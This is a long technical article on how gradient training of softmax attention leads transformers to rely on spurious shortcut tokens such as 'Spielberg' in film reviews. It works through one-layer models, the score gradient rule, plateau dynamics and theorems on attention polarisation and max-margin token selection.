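# How Softmax Attention Comes to Rely on Spurious Tokens During Training

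## Attention, gradient descent and spurious tokens

Most current language models are transformers, a neural-network design in which attention sets how much each piece of the input counts towards the output. The network learns these settings from examples, so it can pick up patterns that don't hold elsewhere. Suppose that most film reviews mentioning Steven Spielberg are favourable. A classifier trained to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones may come to rely on his name, although the name is not itself praise, and then misclassify unfavourable reviews of his films. Such a word is called a spurious token. Most proofs about how attention comes to rely on spurious tokens concern networks with a single attention layer, where one can follow the arithmetic of training by hand.

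### From tokens to attention weights

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words in a text and small patches in an image. It then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used embeddings of 512 numbers. The attention layer uses each embedding to compute three more vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To determine how much token i should count at some position, the layer matches that position's query against token i's key by taking their dot product (multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results). The value holds the content that the layer passes on.

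The dot product, divided by the square root of the number of entries in a key, is the attention score a_i. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because they suspected that very large scores would leave the next step almost unable to learn. That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores into attention weights:

s_i = exp(a_i) / (exp(a_1) + exp(a_2) + … + exp(a_n))

Every weight is positive and the weights sum to one. Take a review cut down to three tokens, with invented scores:

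| Token | Attention score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spielberg | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| boring | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| film | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all three scores would leave the weights unchanged. Raising one token's score lowers the weights of the others. If the score of "Spielberg" rises from 2 to 3, the weights become 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so "boring" loses more than half its weight although its own score has not changed.

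The layer's output at a position is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its attention weight. Practical transformers run several of these calculations, called heads, side by side in each layer, and stack many layers. The original design had eight heads per layer and six layers in each half of the network.

### The one-layer classifier

Theorists usually strip this down to one layer, one head and a yes-or-no answer. In the version that Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, analyse, one extra token supplies the only query, so each input token has a single attention score. An output head then converts each token's content into one number, positive if the content points to the label +1 and negative if it points to −1. Multiply that number by the true label and the result is the value score u_i: how far token i, under the current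 parameters, pushes the output towards the correct answer. The whole classifier then comes down to one line, in which m is the margin:

m = s_1 u_1 + s_2 u_2 + … + s_n u_n

A positive margin means a correct answer. Suppose the three-token review is unfavourable and the value scores are −1 for "Spielberg", +2 for "boring" and 0 for "film". With the weights in the table, the margin is about −0.18 and the classifier gets the review wrong. With the same tokens and value scores but equal weights of one third, the margin would be +0.33 and the answer would be right.

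Token i contributes s_i u_i to the margin, the product of its attention weight and its value score, so a large attention weight alone does not prove that the model relies on the token. A token with weight 0.9 and value score 0 adds nothing to the margin, though it leaves only 0.1 of the weight for all the other tokens.

In the literature, "score" often refers to the value side rather than to the attention score a_i, which is the number that goes into the softmax. Sakamoto and Sato's "token scores" come from the output head, and *Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* (2024) defines a token's score from its value embedding alone.

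Studies also differ in which parts of the model are trained. Sakamoto and Sato train the extra token and the matrix that matches queries to keys. They freeze the output head at a setting that already classifies the class signals correctly, so that any overfitting must arise in the attention. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, train the values together with the attention scores and fix only the final classification direction. They treat the scores as free parameters instead of computing them from queries and keys. Ordinary training of a full transformer updates all of these parts.

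When value scores are frozen, whether a token helps or hurts on a given example is fixed before training, and training can change only how much weight the token gets. When values are trainable, the value of a token that receives more weight also trains faster, which can in turn increase the token's weight. Varre and colleagues prove that in their model this joint training concentrates attention on a single token, an effect known as polarisation.

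### Loss, gradient descent and gradient flow

Training requires a measure of error, which for two-way classification is usually the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin. The loss is close to zero when the margin is large and positive, and grows roughly in proportion to the margin's size when it is large and negative. The unfavourable review above has a margin of −0.18 and a loss of 0.78.

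Gradient descent computes, for every trainable number in the network, how the average loss over the training examples would change if that number rose slightly. This slope is the gradient. It then moves each number a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient

For the logistic loss, each example's contribution to the gradient includes the factor 1 / (1 + exp(m)), called the residual, where m is the example's margin. The residual is 0.018 at margin 4, 0.5 at margin 0, and 0.982 at margin −4. Examples that the network already classifies correctly and confidently therefore have little further influence on training, while the residual for confident mistakes is close to its maximum of 1. A group of examples is saturated when all of them have large positive margins and so contribute almost no gradient.

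The learning rate scales each step, and it can affect more than the speed of training. For a single parameter θ with loss θ²/2, the gradient is θ. A learning rate of 0.1 multiplies θ by 0.9 at each step, so θ shrinks smoothly toward the minimum at zero. A learning rate of 2.5 multiplies θ by −1.5, so θ changes sign at each step and grows in magnitude. In practice, most training estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step, which is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

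Many proofs avoid finite steps by using gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become very small. The parameters then change continuously, so calculus applies. Varre and colleagues use gradient flow and acknowledge that it leaves out the effects of finite steps, adaptive step sizes and randomness. Theorems about gradient flow can still be used to compare a network whose values learn quickly with one whose attention learns quickly, but not to predict the effects of a large learning rate.

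### A spurious token in film reviews

The Spielberg case comes from *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020). Wang and Culotta trained a simple word-counting classifier on sentences from film reviews and examined the words that most influenced it. "Spielberg" counted strongly towards a favourable verdict, as did "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", while the name of the action-film actor Steven Seagal counted more towards an unfavourable verdict than "failure" did. They call a word's link with the label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. One way to test this is to find near-identical contexts with a different word in its place. The label changes between "refreshing to see" and "rare to see", but it stays the same between a favourable phrase about Spielberg's direction and a matching phrase about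 the direction of someone called Kevin.

In the terms used for attention, "enjoyable" is an intended token, which carries the feature that determines the label. "Spielberg" is a shortcut token, which agrees with the label in most training examples but doesn't determine it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction between "genuine" and "spurious" tokens in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*. In their example, a classifier marks a review as favourable although the reviewer, who calls Spielberg a great storyteller, was disappointed this time. They also point out that "Spielberg" would not help classify restaurant reviews, whereas "good" and "terrible" would.

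The strength of a shortcut is its agreement rate r, the fraction of training examples containing the shortcut in which it points to the correct label. The rate is limited to those examples because most real reviews mention neither Spielberg nor Seagal, though artificial data sets usually put a shortcut in every example. If 1,000 reviews contain such a name and r is 0.9, the name points to the correct label in 900 of them, called the majority examples. It points to the wrong label in the other 100, the minority examples, such as a negative review of a Spielberg film. A classifier that used only the name would score 90 per cent on these reviews, with 100 per cent on the majority and zero on the minority. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026), which studies networks without attention, uses the same division but reports the minority's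 share λ, so r = 1 − λ.

Examples in these groups have unequal influence on the gradient because their residuals differ. If that name-only classifier reaches a margin of 2.2 on every majority example and −2.2 on every minority example, the residuals are 0.1 and 0.9. The 100 minority reviews then have the same total weight in the gradient as the other 900.

Without minority examples, no training example penalizes reliance on the spurious token. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny training set in which three favourable reviews all contain the word "performances" and the one unfavourable review does not. The words of praise vary ("excellent", "exquisite", "stunning"), so a classifier can fit all three favourable reviews more simply by learning the word "performances"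 alone. A classifier that has done so labels "lackluster performances" favourable.

A high agreement rate does not guarantee that a trained network uses the shortcut. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for surface patterns in a data set of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They then edited out each pattern while keeping the meaning, and checked whether the network's prediction changed. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, raised the odds of a contradiction about tenfold, but neither of the two pretrained language models they tested, BERT and RoBERTa, depended on it. Three other patterns tied to contradiction influenced BERT but not RoBERTa. Even when a token is spurious in the data, reliance on it has to be established separately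 for each network.

### Three kinds of wrong target

Researchers describe three quite different situations as attention going to the wrong token, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

**Relying on a shortcut.** Here the token correlates with the label across many training examples, as "Spielberg" does. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) gives a simple case using sequences of five whole numbers. The label is whether the sum is odd or even, and the shortcut is whether the largest number is odd or even. For 3, 7, 13, 5, 3 the two agree. For 3, 7, 12, 5, 4 the sum is odd but the largest number is even, which makes it a minority example. This task has no single intended token, since the sum depends on all five numbers. The shortcut carries no information when r equals the accuracy of random guessing, which is one half with two possible labels and one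 third with three. The sign of shortcut reliance is accuracy near zero, well below chance, on new examples where the shortcut contradicts the label.

A network can also learn a shortcut for finding the right token. In *QUEST*, Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to locate one unusual vector in a sequence and copy an answer from it. In about half the samples, a shared, easily learned pattern also marked this vector. Some networks learned to look only for that pattern, so they attended to the correct token in those samples, but the method did not carry over to the rest.

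**Memorising noise.** Suppose a glowing review is labelled unfavourable by mistake. A network cannot fit that label by attending to the words of praise. It can fit it by shifting attention, for this one review, to another token that happens to push the prediction towards unfavourable, perhaps a date or an unusual spelling. Such a noise token has no general relation to the label and is useful only for memorising a single example. Sakamoto and Sato study this situation using artificial data with a small fraction of the labels flipped. Each input has one relevant token with a strong class signal, some tokens with faint signals (one of them pointing to the wrong class) and some that are pure noise. To fit a flipped label, the network has to move its attention away from the relevant token.

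How readily this happens depends on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the length of the class-signal vector divided by the typical length of the random noise added to it. In one experiment, the signal has length 20 and the noise is spread over 2,000 dimensions, which gives it a length of about 45 and an SNR of about 0.45. The network has memorised its training set if it reproduces even the wrong labels. This may or may not make it do worse on new data.

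Attention can settle on one or a few tokens even when others also indicate the correct label. Varre and colleagues divided a vocabulary into separate sets, one for each label, and drew all the tokens of an input from a single set, so any one token identifies the label. Changing one token was often enough to reverse the prediction of a transformer with one layer and one head, but the effect faded as they added heads and layers. Govindarajan and colleagues found a similar weakness with a photograph of several macaws. A standard image transformer concentrated on a few of the birds, and when noise covered those, it answered "spoonbill", although other macaws were still visible. None of the tokens is spurious in these cases, and accuracy on ordinary new data does not reveal the weakness, which appears when someone alters the tokens that attention has settled on.

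## How gradient steps move attention towards a shortcut: a worked example

Gradient descent can move attention to the intended token or to a shortcut, depending on how it changes the attention scores. For the one-layer classifier, a short formula gives the change at each step. We can use it in a model with four tokens to find under what conditions attention first moves to the shortcut, and roughly how long it takes to move back.

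### The gradient on an attention score

A score affects the attention weights, which affect the margin m, which affects the loss. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to the score is the product of the slopes of these steps.

The slope of the logistic loss with respect to the margin is −g, where g = 1 / (1 + exp(m)) is the residual. The margin is s_1 u_1 + … + s_n u_n, so its slope with respect to the weight s_j is the value score u_j. That leaves the softmax Jacobian, which lists the slope of every attention weight with respect to every score:

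slope of s_i with respect to a_i = s_i (1 − s_i)

slope of s_j with respect to a_i = −s_i s_j, for every other token j

Raising a_i therefore raises s_i and takes the same total amount from the other tokens, in proportion to the weights they already have. Multiplying the slopes and adding over all tokens gives

gradient on a_i = −g × s_i × (u_i − ū), where ū = s_1 u_1 + … + s_n u_n

Here ū is the attention-weighted average of the value scores, which in this classifier is the margin. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so one step on one example changes a_i by the learning rate times g × s_i × (u_i − ū). Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the same rule for an attention head with many queries and any number of possible answers. Their term in brackets has the opposite sign because they measure how much a token's value raises the loss, whereas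 u_i measures how much it pushes towards the correct answer.

The unfavourable Spielberg review had a margin of −0.18, which gives a residual of 0.544. At a learning rate of 1, the scores change as follows:

| Token | Attention weight | Value score | Value score minus average | Change in attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielberg | 0.665 | −1 | −0.82 | −0.298 |
| boring | 0.245 | +2 | +2.18 | +0.290 |
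| film | 0.090 | 0 | +0.18 | +0.009 |

The changes add up to zero, apart from rounding. This is true for any weights and value scores, because deviations from a weighted average cancel under the same weights, so one token's attention score can rise only if another's falls. The score for "film" rises slightly, even though the word contributes nothing to the prediction, because the average is below zero.

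A helpful token can also lose attention. Suppose two tokens have equal attention weights and value scores of 1 and 3. Both push towards the correct answer, but the first token's value score is below the average of 2, so a gradient step lowers its attention score. An intended token that is right on every example can lose attention in this way to a shortcut with a larger value score.

Varre and colleagues compare the rule to replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory in which a type spreads when its fitness exceeds the population average. They attribute softmax's polarising effect to this subtraction of the average. If the network instead used a sigmoid function to turn each score into a weight separately, it would not subtract an average, and every token with a positive value score would gain weight.

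### Tokens with little attention

Because of the factor s_i, a token's score changes slowly when the token has little attention. Since ū includes token i, s_i (u_i − ū) also equals s_i (1 − s_i) times the gap between u_i and the average over the other tokens. The product s_i (1 − s_i) is 0.19 at a weight of 0.25, but only 0.02 at a weight of 0.02 or 0.98, so a dominant token's score also changes slowly, in either direction. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) describes how gradients vanish for any token whose attention is close to zero, and for all tokens once one token has nearly all the attention.

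This can keep training from increasing the attention on a useful token. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that backpropagation through the softmax can shrink the gradient on a score to near zero, even when a small change in the attention weight would greatly change the output.

Low attention also slows the learning of a token's content. The margin contains the term s_i u_i, so the gradient on u_i is −g s_i, and a token with a fiftieth of the attention gets a fiftieth of the gradient it would get with full attention. Agarwal and colleagues describe a feedback loop. If a token's value is more helpful than average, its score rises. Its greater attention weight then makes its value adapt faster to the errors of the positions that attend to it, which makes it more helpful still. Their derivation applies to any helpful value,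 including one that helps only because of a correlation in the training set. Govindarajan and colleagues also conclude that once attention has concentrated on an easily learned spurious pattern, the other tokens contribute less to the updates and the pattern becomes harder to unlearn.

### A model with four tokens

The following model is an illustration and not a published theorem. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and n = 4 tokens:

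- The intended token carries the number c × y. Its strength c is 1, and it is right on every example.
- The shortcut token carries b × y in a fraction r of the examples and −b × y in the rest. Its strength b is 1.5 and r is 0.9.
- Two noise tokens carry random signs that have no relation to y.

Each token type has one attention score, shared by all examples, and one readout, the trainable number that the classifier multiplies the token's content by. Let v_int and v_short be the readouts of the intended and shortcut tokens. The intended token's value score is c × v_int on every example. The shortcut token's value score is b × v_short on majority examples and −b × v_short on minority examples. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) uses a model of the same form, with one attention score and one output weight for each symbol of an alphabet.

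All scores start equal, so every token starts with an attention weight of 1/4. All readouts start at zero. Training is gradient flow on the average loss over a very large set of examples. Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 bring t to 1. The readouts of the noise tokens stay at zero because the tokens' random signs average out.

### Which token gains attention first

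At the start every value score is zero, so no token is above average and the scores don't move. Only the readouts do. Every margin is zero, every residual is therefore one half, and the readouts grow at these rates:

rate of v_int = ½ × (1/n) × c

rate of v_short = ½ × (1/n) × (2r − 1) b

The factor 2r − 1 arises because the majority examples (a fraction r) push the shortcut's readout up, while the minority (a fraction 1 − r) push it down. After a short time t, v_int is ct/(2n) and v_short is (2r − 1)bt/(2n). With the numbers above, these are 0.125t and 0.15t.

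The value scores are now no longer zero. The intended token's is c²t/(2n). The shortcut's, averaged over all examples, is (2r − 1)²b²t/(2n), with 2r − 1 squared because the shortcut's disagreements with the label count twice: they slow the growth of its readout, and they make its value score negative on the minority examples. By the score rule, the shortcut's score pulls ahead of the intended token's at a rate of 1/(2n) times the difference between these averages. Adding this up over time gives

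shortcut's score − intended token's score ≈ t² [(2r − 1)² b² − c²] / (8n²)

Attention therefore favours the shortcut early in training when (2r − 1)b is greater than c. The shortcut must be more than twice as strong as the intended feature at r = 0.75, more than 1.25 times as strong at r = 0.9, and more than about 1.02 times as strong at r = 0.99. The example's shortcut meets this condition, since 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, which is greater than c. If the shortcut were no stronger than the intended feature, attention would not favour it early in training at any r below 1.

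The gap grows with t² rather than t because attention starts to shift only after the readouts have begun to learn. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, found the same order of events in a regression task where the answer depends only on the last of T random vectors. Their model also has free attention scores that start equal and output weights that initially have no connection to the answer. The scores receive no signal until the output weights have begun to align with the correct ones, after which each speeds up the other's learning. The length of the initial plateau is roughly proportional to T, just as the time needed to reach a given gap in the four-token formula is proportional to n. Standard transformers with two layers and four heads also had a plateau followed by a sharp drop in loss, though the plateau's length depended somewhat differently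 on T.

Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that the order of the training steps affects whether a network learns the task. The network must decide whether a string contains one particular symbol, which it has to discover. Training fails for at least one choice of symbol if it takes one gradient step on the attention scores and then trains only the output weights. It succeeds if it takes one step on the output weights first, then one on attention, and then trains the output weights to the end. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021) reported a similar sequence in translation models built on LSTMs, an older kind of network. These models first learned which words translate which from co-occurrence statistics, and this knowledge then drove the learning of attention.

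The early readouts thus matter a great deal, and they depend on little more than how often each token appears with each label. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2025) studies a one-layer classifier with a fixed output direction and trainable embeddings. It proves that a single gradient step moves each token's embedding along the output direction roughly in proportion to the token's signed frequency, which is its number of occurrences in positive examples minus its number in negative ones, divided by the total number of tokens. For a token that appears once in each of a fixed number of reviews and always points to the favourable label, the signed frequency is proportional to 2r − 1.

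Signed frequency also makes "strength" concrete. Suppose "Spielberg" occurs in 90 favourable reviews and 10 unfavourable ones, while a word of praise occurs in 50 favourable reviews and no unfavourable ones. The differences are 80 and 50, so the name gets the larger readout after the first step, even though it is a less reliable sign of a favourable review. In real text, a shortcut can be stronger than an intended token because it is more common.

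This early preference does not depend on the softmax. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) trained linear classifiers, which have no attention, on data with one always-correct feature and one spurious feature of size B. They found that the first updates push the spurious feature's weight by (2p − 1)B, where p is the agreement rate. With a softmax, the token with the better early readout also takes attention from the other.

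### The early lead can reverse

The t² formula holds only while all margins are close to zero. Following the same equations numerically gives these attention weights:

| Time t | Intended token | Shortcut token | Each noise token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 13 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

The shortcut's lead peaks at around t = 13, and the intended token overtakes it shortly after t = 19. The minority examples cause this reversal. By t = 13 the residual has fallen to about 0.22 on the majority examples but risen to 0.61 on the minority examples. On the minority examples, the shortcut's value score is also far below average and the intended token's is far above it, so each one now moves attention towards the intended token much more strongly than each majority example moves it the other way.

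An early lead is therefore not enough to make a shortcut last. With these strengths and equal training speeds, the intended token keeps enough attention throughout training for the network to go on learning from it. A shortcut can last, however, if the network fits it before it can use the intended feature at all. This may happen in Chou and Hoang's task, where the label is whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even, since no single token carries the answer. At r = 0.9, their one-layer networks finished training with an average of 0.987 of the attention on the largest number, the shortcut, and none had learned to generalise.

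### When only the shortcut is in use

To see what happens from such a position, we assume a start where the four-token model has already fitted the shortcut as well as it can, the intended token's readout is still zero, and that token's attention weight is 0.02. We have to assume this state because the run in the table never comes near it.

Let M be the margin on majority examples, so that the margin on minority examples is −M. The model has made the best use of the shortcut when the two groups push its readout equally hard in opposite directions:

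r / (1 + exp(M)) = (1 − r) / (1 + exp(−M))

The solution is M = ln(r / (1 − r)), which is ln 9 = 2.20 at r = 0.9. The name-only classifier of film reviews was at this solution, with residuals of 1 − r = 0.1 on the majority and r = 0.9 on the minority. The average loss is −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r) = 0.325, down from 0.693 at the start of training. No classifier that uses only the shortcut can achieve a lower loss.

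The mean residual is now r(1 − r) + (1 − r)r = 2r(1 − r) = 0.18, whereas it was 0.5 at the start. Every example still pushes the intended token's readout upwards, because that token is always right. But the speed at which the readout grows is the mean residual times the token's attention weight times c. Compared with the start of training:

| | Start of training | Shortcut-only state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
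| Mean residual | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Intended token's attention weight | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Growth rate of its readout | 0.125 | 0.0036 | 0.029 |

Learning from the intended token is now about 35 times slower than at the start. The loss accounts for a factor of about 2.8, because the shortcut already gives the right answer on most examples, which leaves them with small residuals. The remaining factor of 12.5 comes from the softmax, which has shifted attention away from the token. The loss multiplies the speed of learning by 4r(1 − r), which falls from 0.36 at r = 0.9 to about 0.04 at r = 0.99. With the same attention weight of 0.02, learning would then be about 316 times slower than at the start.

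Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, derive the same margin and the same factor 4r(1 − r) for a network without attention, also assuming that part of it has already fitted the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, in a different network without attention, the shortcut competes with the intended feature and eventually suppresses it. A shortcut can therefore slow the learning of the intended feature without softmax, though in the worked model softmax slows that learning considerably further.

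### Leaving the plateau

The minority examples have residuals of 0.9, but there are so few of them that the two groups have equal total weight in the gradient, as with the film reviews. While the intended token's readout is zero, the majority raises the shortcut's score by as much as the minority lowers it, so attention stays where it is.

All the examples push the intended token's readout in the same direction, and this breaks the balance. As the readout grows, the token's value score rises above the average and its attention score begins to climb. The extra attention makes the readout grow faster, which increases attention further. This is the feedback loop that Agarwal and colleagues describe, now favouring the intended token.

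The loop is slow to start. By a rough calculation from the same equations, the intended token's attention weight is still below 0.05 after 200 units of time, and the loss has fallen only from 0.325 to about 0.318. The intended token overtakes the shortcut at around t = 260, compared with about t = 19 when starting from equal attention. Anyone who stopped training at t = 150 would see a nearly flat loss curve and a classifier that relied almost entirely on the shortcut, and could easily mistake this for the final result.

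In this model, the shortcut-only state at any r below 1 is a long plateau that gradient flow eventually leaves. The shortcut's influence may fade slowly even after the intended feature has taken over. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that in their linear classifiers, when p is below 1, the spurious feature's contribution relative to the correct feature's shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t. At that rate, the relative contribution at t = 100 would not halve until about t = 10,000.

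At r = 1 the balance never forms, because there are no minority examples to push the shortcut's readout or score down. On every example, the shortcut's value score is above the average and the intended token's is below it, so each update moves a little more attention to the shortcut. The intended token's readout still grows, but more and more slowly as its attention weight shrinks and the residuals approach zero. The classifier gets every training example right.

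### Simplifications behind the example

These results depend on several simplifications. Each token type has a single attention score for all examples, so the model cannot attend to the shortcut in majority examples and to the intended token in the rest. A real transformer calculates its scores from queries and keys, which can adapt to each input. Their updates are also coupled, because a gradient step changes each query by a combination of keys and each key by a combination of queries. Govindarajan and colleagues argue that queries and keys can therefore increase each other's size and concentrate attention faster than scores trained directly would.

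In this example, the model can read each feature from the start through a single number. In practice, the intended feature may be a combination of several words that the network must first learn to recognise, which would give the shortcut a longer head start. The model also starts with equal scores and zero readouts, whereas random initial values could favour either token.

The training set is large enough that noise averages out. In a small one, noise tokens would correlate by chance with the labels of particular examples, and the classifier could use them to memorise some minority examples. That would shrink the residuals needed for the intended token to regain attention.

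Finally, the model has one layer and one head, and its scores and readouts are learned at the same speed by gradient flow. Separate learning rates would multiply the early score gap by the product of the two rates and change the length of the plateau, but the condition (2r − 1)b > c would stay the same.

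## Proofs that softmax attention narrows to one token

The run of the four-token model followed attention for one set of numbers. Two groups of theorems describe more generally where attention ends up. Varre and colleagues prove that training values and attention scores together leads to polarisation, even on a task that evenly spread attention would solve just as well. An older line of results, which began with *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023), mostly assumes frozen values and identifies which token in each training sequence attention can settle on.

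### The value-softmax model

Varre and colleagues reduce an attention head to a matrix V, with one column of values per token, and a list of attention scores a_i. Both are free parameters. The output β is the sum of the columns, each multiplied by its attention weight. The loss is the logistic loss of the margin β*·β, where the fixed direction β* represents the correct answer. Token i's value score u_i is the dot product of its column with β*.

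The margin's gradient with respect to column i is s_i β*, so gradient flow adds g s_i β* to that column per unit of time, where g is again the residual. With β* scaled to length one, this gives the first equation below, and the second is the score rule from the worked example.

rate of u_i = g s_i

rate of a_i = g s_i (u_i − ū)

Varre and colleagues print both equations with a minus sign in front. This is a slip, because the minus sign would make the loss rise and their proofs use a plus sign.

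Because there is only one target, the model is in effect trained on a single example over and over. No token can be right on some examples and wrong on others, and every value score rises throughout training. The theorems also assume that, at the start of training, all attention scores are equal and no two tokens have the same value score. Random initial values satisfy the second assumption almost surely.

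### Why the leading token stays ahead

The first theorem shows that tokens keep their initial ranking by value score during training, and that the gaps between their scores only grow. The token that starts with the highest value score immediately gains the largest attention weight.

The proof tracks exp(−a_i) instead of a_i, which removes the awkward factor s_i. Let A be the sum of exp(a_k) over all tokens. For any two tokens i and j, the average ū cancels, leaving

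rate of [exp(−a_j) − exp(−a_i)] = (g/A) (u_i − u_j)

rate of (u_i − u_j) = (g/A) [exp(a_i) − exp(a_j)]

If token i has a higher value score than another token, the first equation increases its lead in attention score, and the second then increases its lead in value score. Varre and colleagues multiply the two leads together. This product starts at zero, because the attention scores start equal, and its rate of change is always positive. The product therefore stays positive from then on, so token i can never lose either lead.

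The theorem extends to any weights of the form f(a_i) / (f(a_1) + … + f(a_n)) where f is positive and increasing, because these also subtract an average. Varre and colleagues did not see the same narrowing when they gave each token a separate sigmoid weight.

### How fast attention narrows

Call the leading token 0, and let q_j = s_j / s_0 be the attention on token j relative to the leader. The equations for a_j and a_0 give

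rate of q_j = −g s_0 q_j [q_j (u_0 − u_j) + (1 − q_j)(u_0 − ū)]

Both terms in the square brackets are positive or zero, so dropping the second can only understate the fall. The leader has at least 1/n of the attention, and u_0 − u_j never drops below δ, the smallest gap between any two value scores at the start. Hence q_j falls at least as fast as g (δ/n) q_j². Integrating gives the bound

s_j / s_0 ≤ 1 / (1 + (δ/n) G(t))

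where G(t) is the integrated residual, the total of g from the start of training to time t. Everything now depends on whether G grows without limit.

G, the integral of the residual g over time, grows without bound, but only like log t. The leader's value score u_0 rises at rate g s_0, which is at most g, so G is at least the total rise in u_0. The margin cannot exceed u_0, so g is at least 1 / (1 + exp(u_0)). Since s_0 is at least 1/n, exp(u_0) grows at least in proportion to t, and u_0 grows at least like log t. In the limit, the loss goes to zero and the leader receives all the attention.

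The guaranteed rate is extremely slow. For two tokens whose value scores start at 0.1 and 0, the middle column below gives the times found by solving the equations numerically, and the last column gives the times at which the bound first guarantees the same result.

| Leader's attention weight | Time reached | Time guaranteed by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | about 360 | more than 10^76 |
| 0.99 | about 480,000 | more than 10^840 |

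The theorem therefore establishes where attention ends up but doesn't usefully predict when it gets there. Varre and colleagues also derive a faster rate, under which the other tokens' weights shrink like 1/(log t)². Even at that rate, squaring the training time only cuts the remaining attention to a quarter. In the two-token run, the loss has already fallen to about 0.003 when the leading token's weight reaches 0.91, so a practitioner would probably stop training long before it reaches 0.99.

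Varre and colleagues also show that the losing tokens' value scores stay below a fixed ceiling, while the leading token's grows without bound. In the two-token run, the second token's value score never passes about 3.4, even though that token started only 0.1 behind and the model could have learned the task equally well from it.

They apply the same argument to a sequence in which every position must produce the same output. Attention at every position then narrows to the same token. They offer this as an explanation for attention sinks, tokens (often the first in the text) that collect most of the attention in language models even when their content seems irrelevant.

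### Squared loss stops the process early

Squared loss, here ½‖β* − β‖², penalises the distance between the output and a target. With all values starting at zero, the equations keep the same form, with plus signs, but the factor g becomes 1 − m. This factor reaches zero when the output hits the target, whereas the logistic residual never reaches zero. Varre and colleagues show that the factor shrinks exponentially, so its total over training is finite, and attention moves towards the leader and then stops.

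With two tokens that start at attention weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the first token's weight ends at only about 0.575, whereas under logistic loss it would rise to 1. Slower fitting gives attention more time to narrow, and in their regression experiments Varre and colleagues found sharper attention when the problem was harder for gradient descent to solve. They also saw partial narrowing when the target was a probability distribution over several answers instead of a single correct label.

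### What joint training adds

Varre and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the joint training of scores and values, not to the softmax alone. But attention can also narrow when the values are frozen. For example, if two tokens have frozen value scores of 1 and 3, the margin is highest when the second token has all the attention, so gradient descent reduces the loss by moving more and more attention to it.

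In the value-softmax model, by contrast, the loss could go to zero with every attention weight fixed at 1/n, because the values can grow instead. Gradient flow narrows attention even though the task does not require it, and explaining this requires considering how the values and attention weights train together. This joint training also makes the outcome depend on small initial differences. In a network without the softmax, whose output is V times a, training also makes all the columns of V point nearly the same way, but the entries of a can stay spread over many tokens.

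The comparison with replicator dynamics becomes exact when attention scores are trained with the natural gradient. In the replicator equation, a type's share s_i changes at rate s_i (f_i − f̄), where f_i is its fitness and f̄ the population average. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the attention weights rather than the scores, cancels an extra factor of s_i and yields this equation. Ordinary gradient descent follows what the paper calls a "warped" version. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) uses the same cancellation to update the choices of a reinforcement-learning system.

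The warping matters when a token has little attention. Suppose the intended token has 0.02 of the attention, the shortcut has 0.98, and the intended token's value score is higher by 1. If we leave out the residual, which scales both rules equally, the ratio of intended to shortcut attention grows by a factor of e in one unit of time under the replicator equation. Under ordinary gradient descent, the ratio initially grows about 25 times more slowly.

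### Max-margin token selection

Tarzanagh and colleagues freeze the output head and train the query vector p of one extra token. Token t in training sequence i has a key k_it, and its attention score is the dot product p·k_it. Its value score stays fixed throughout training.

The margin is a weighted average of value scores, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. It reaches that maximum only if one token has all the attention, which no finite attention scores can achieve. Gradient descent therefore keeps increasing the length of p, and the theorems concern the direction in which p grows.

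To find the possible directions, pick one token α_i in each training sequence and solve

minimise the length of p, subject to p·k_iα_i − p·k_it ≥ 1 for every sequence i and every other token t in it

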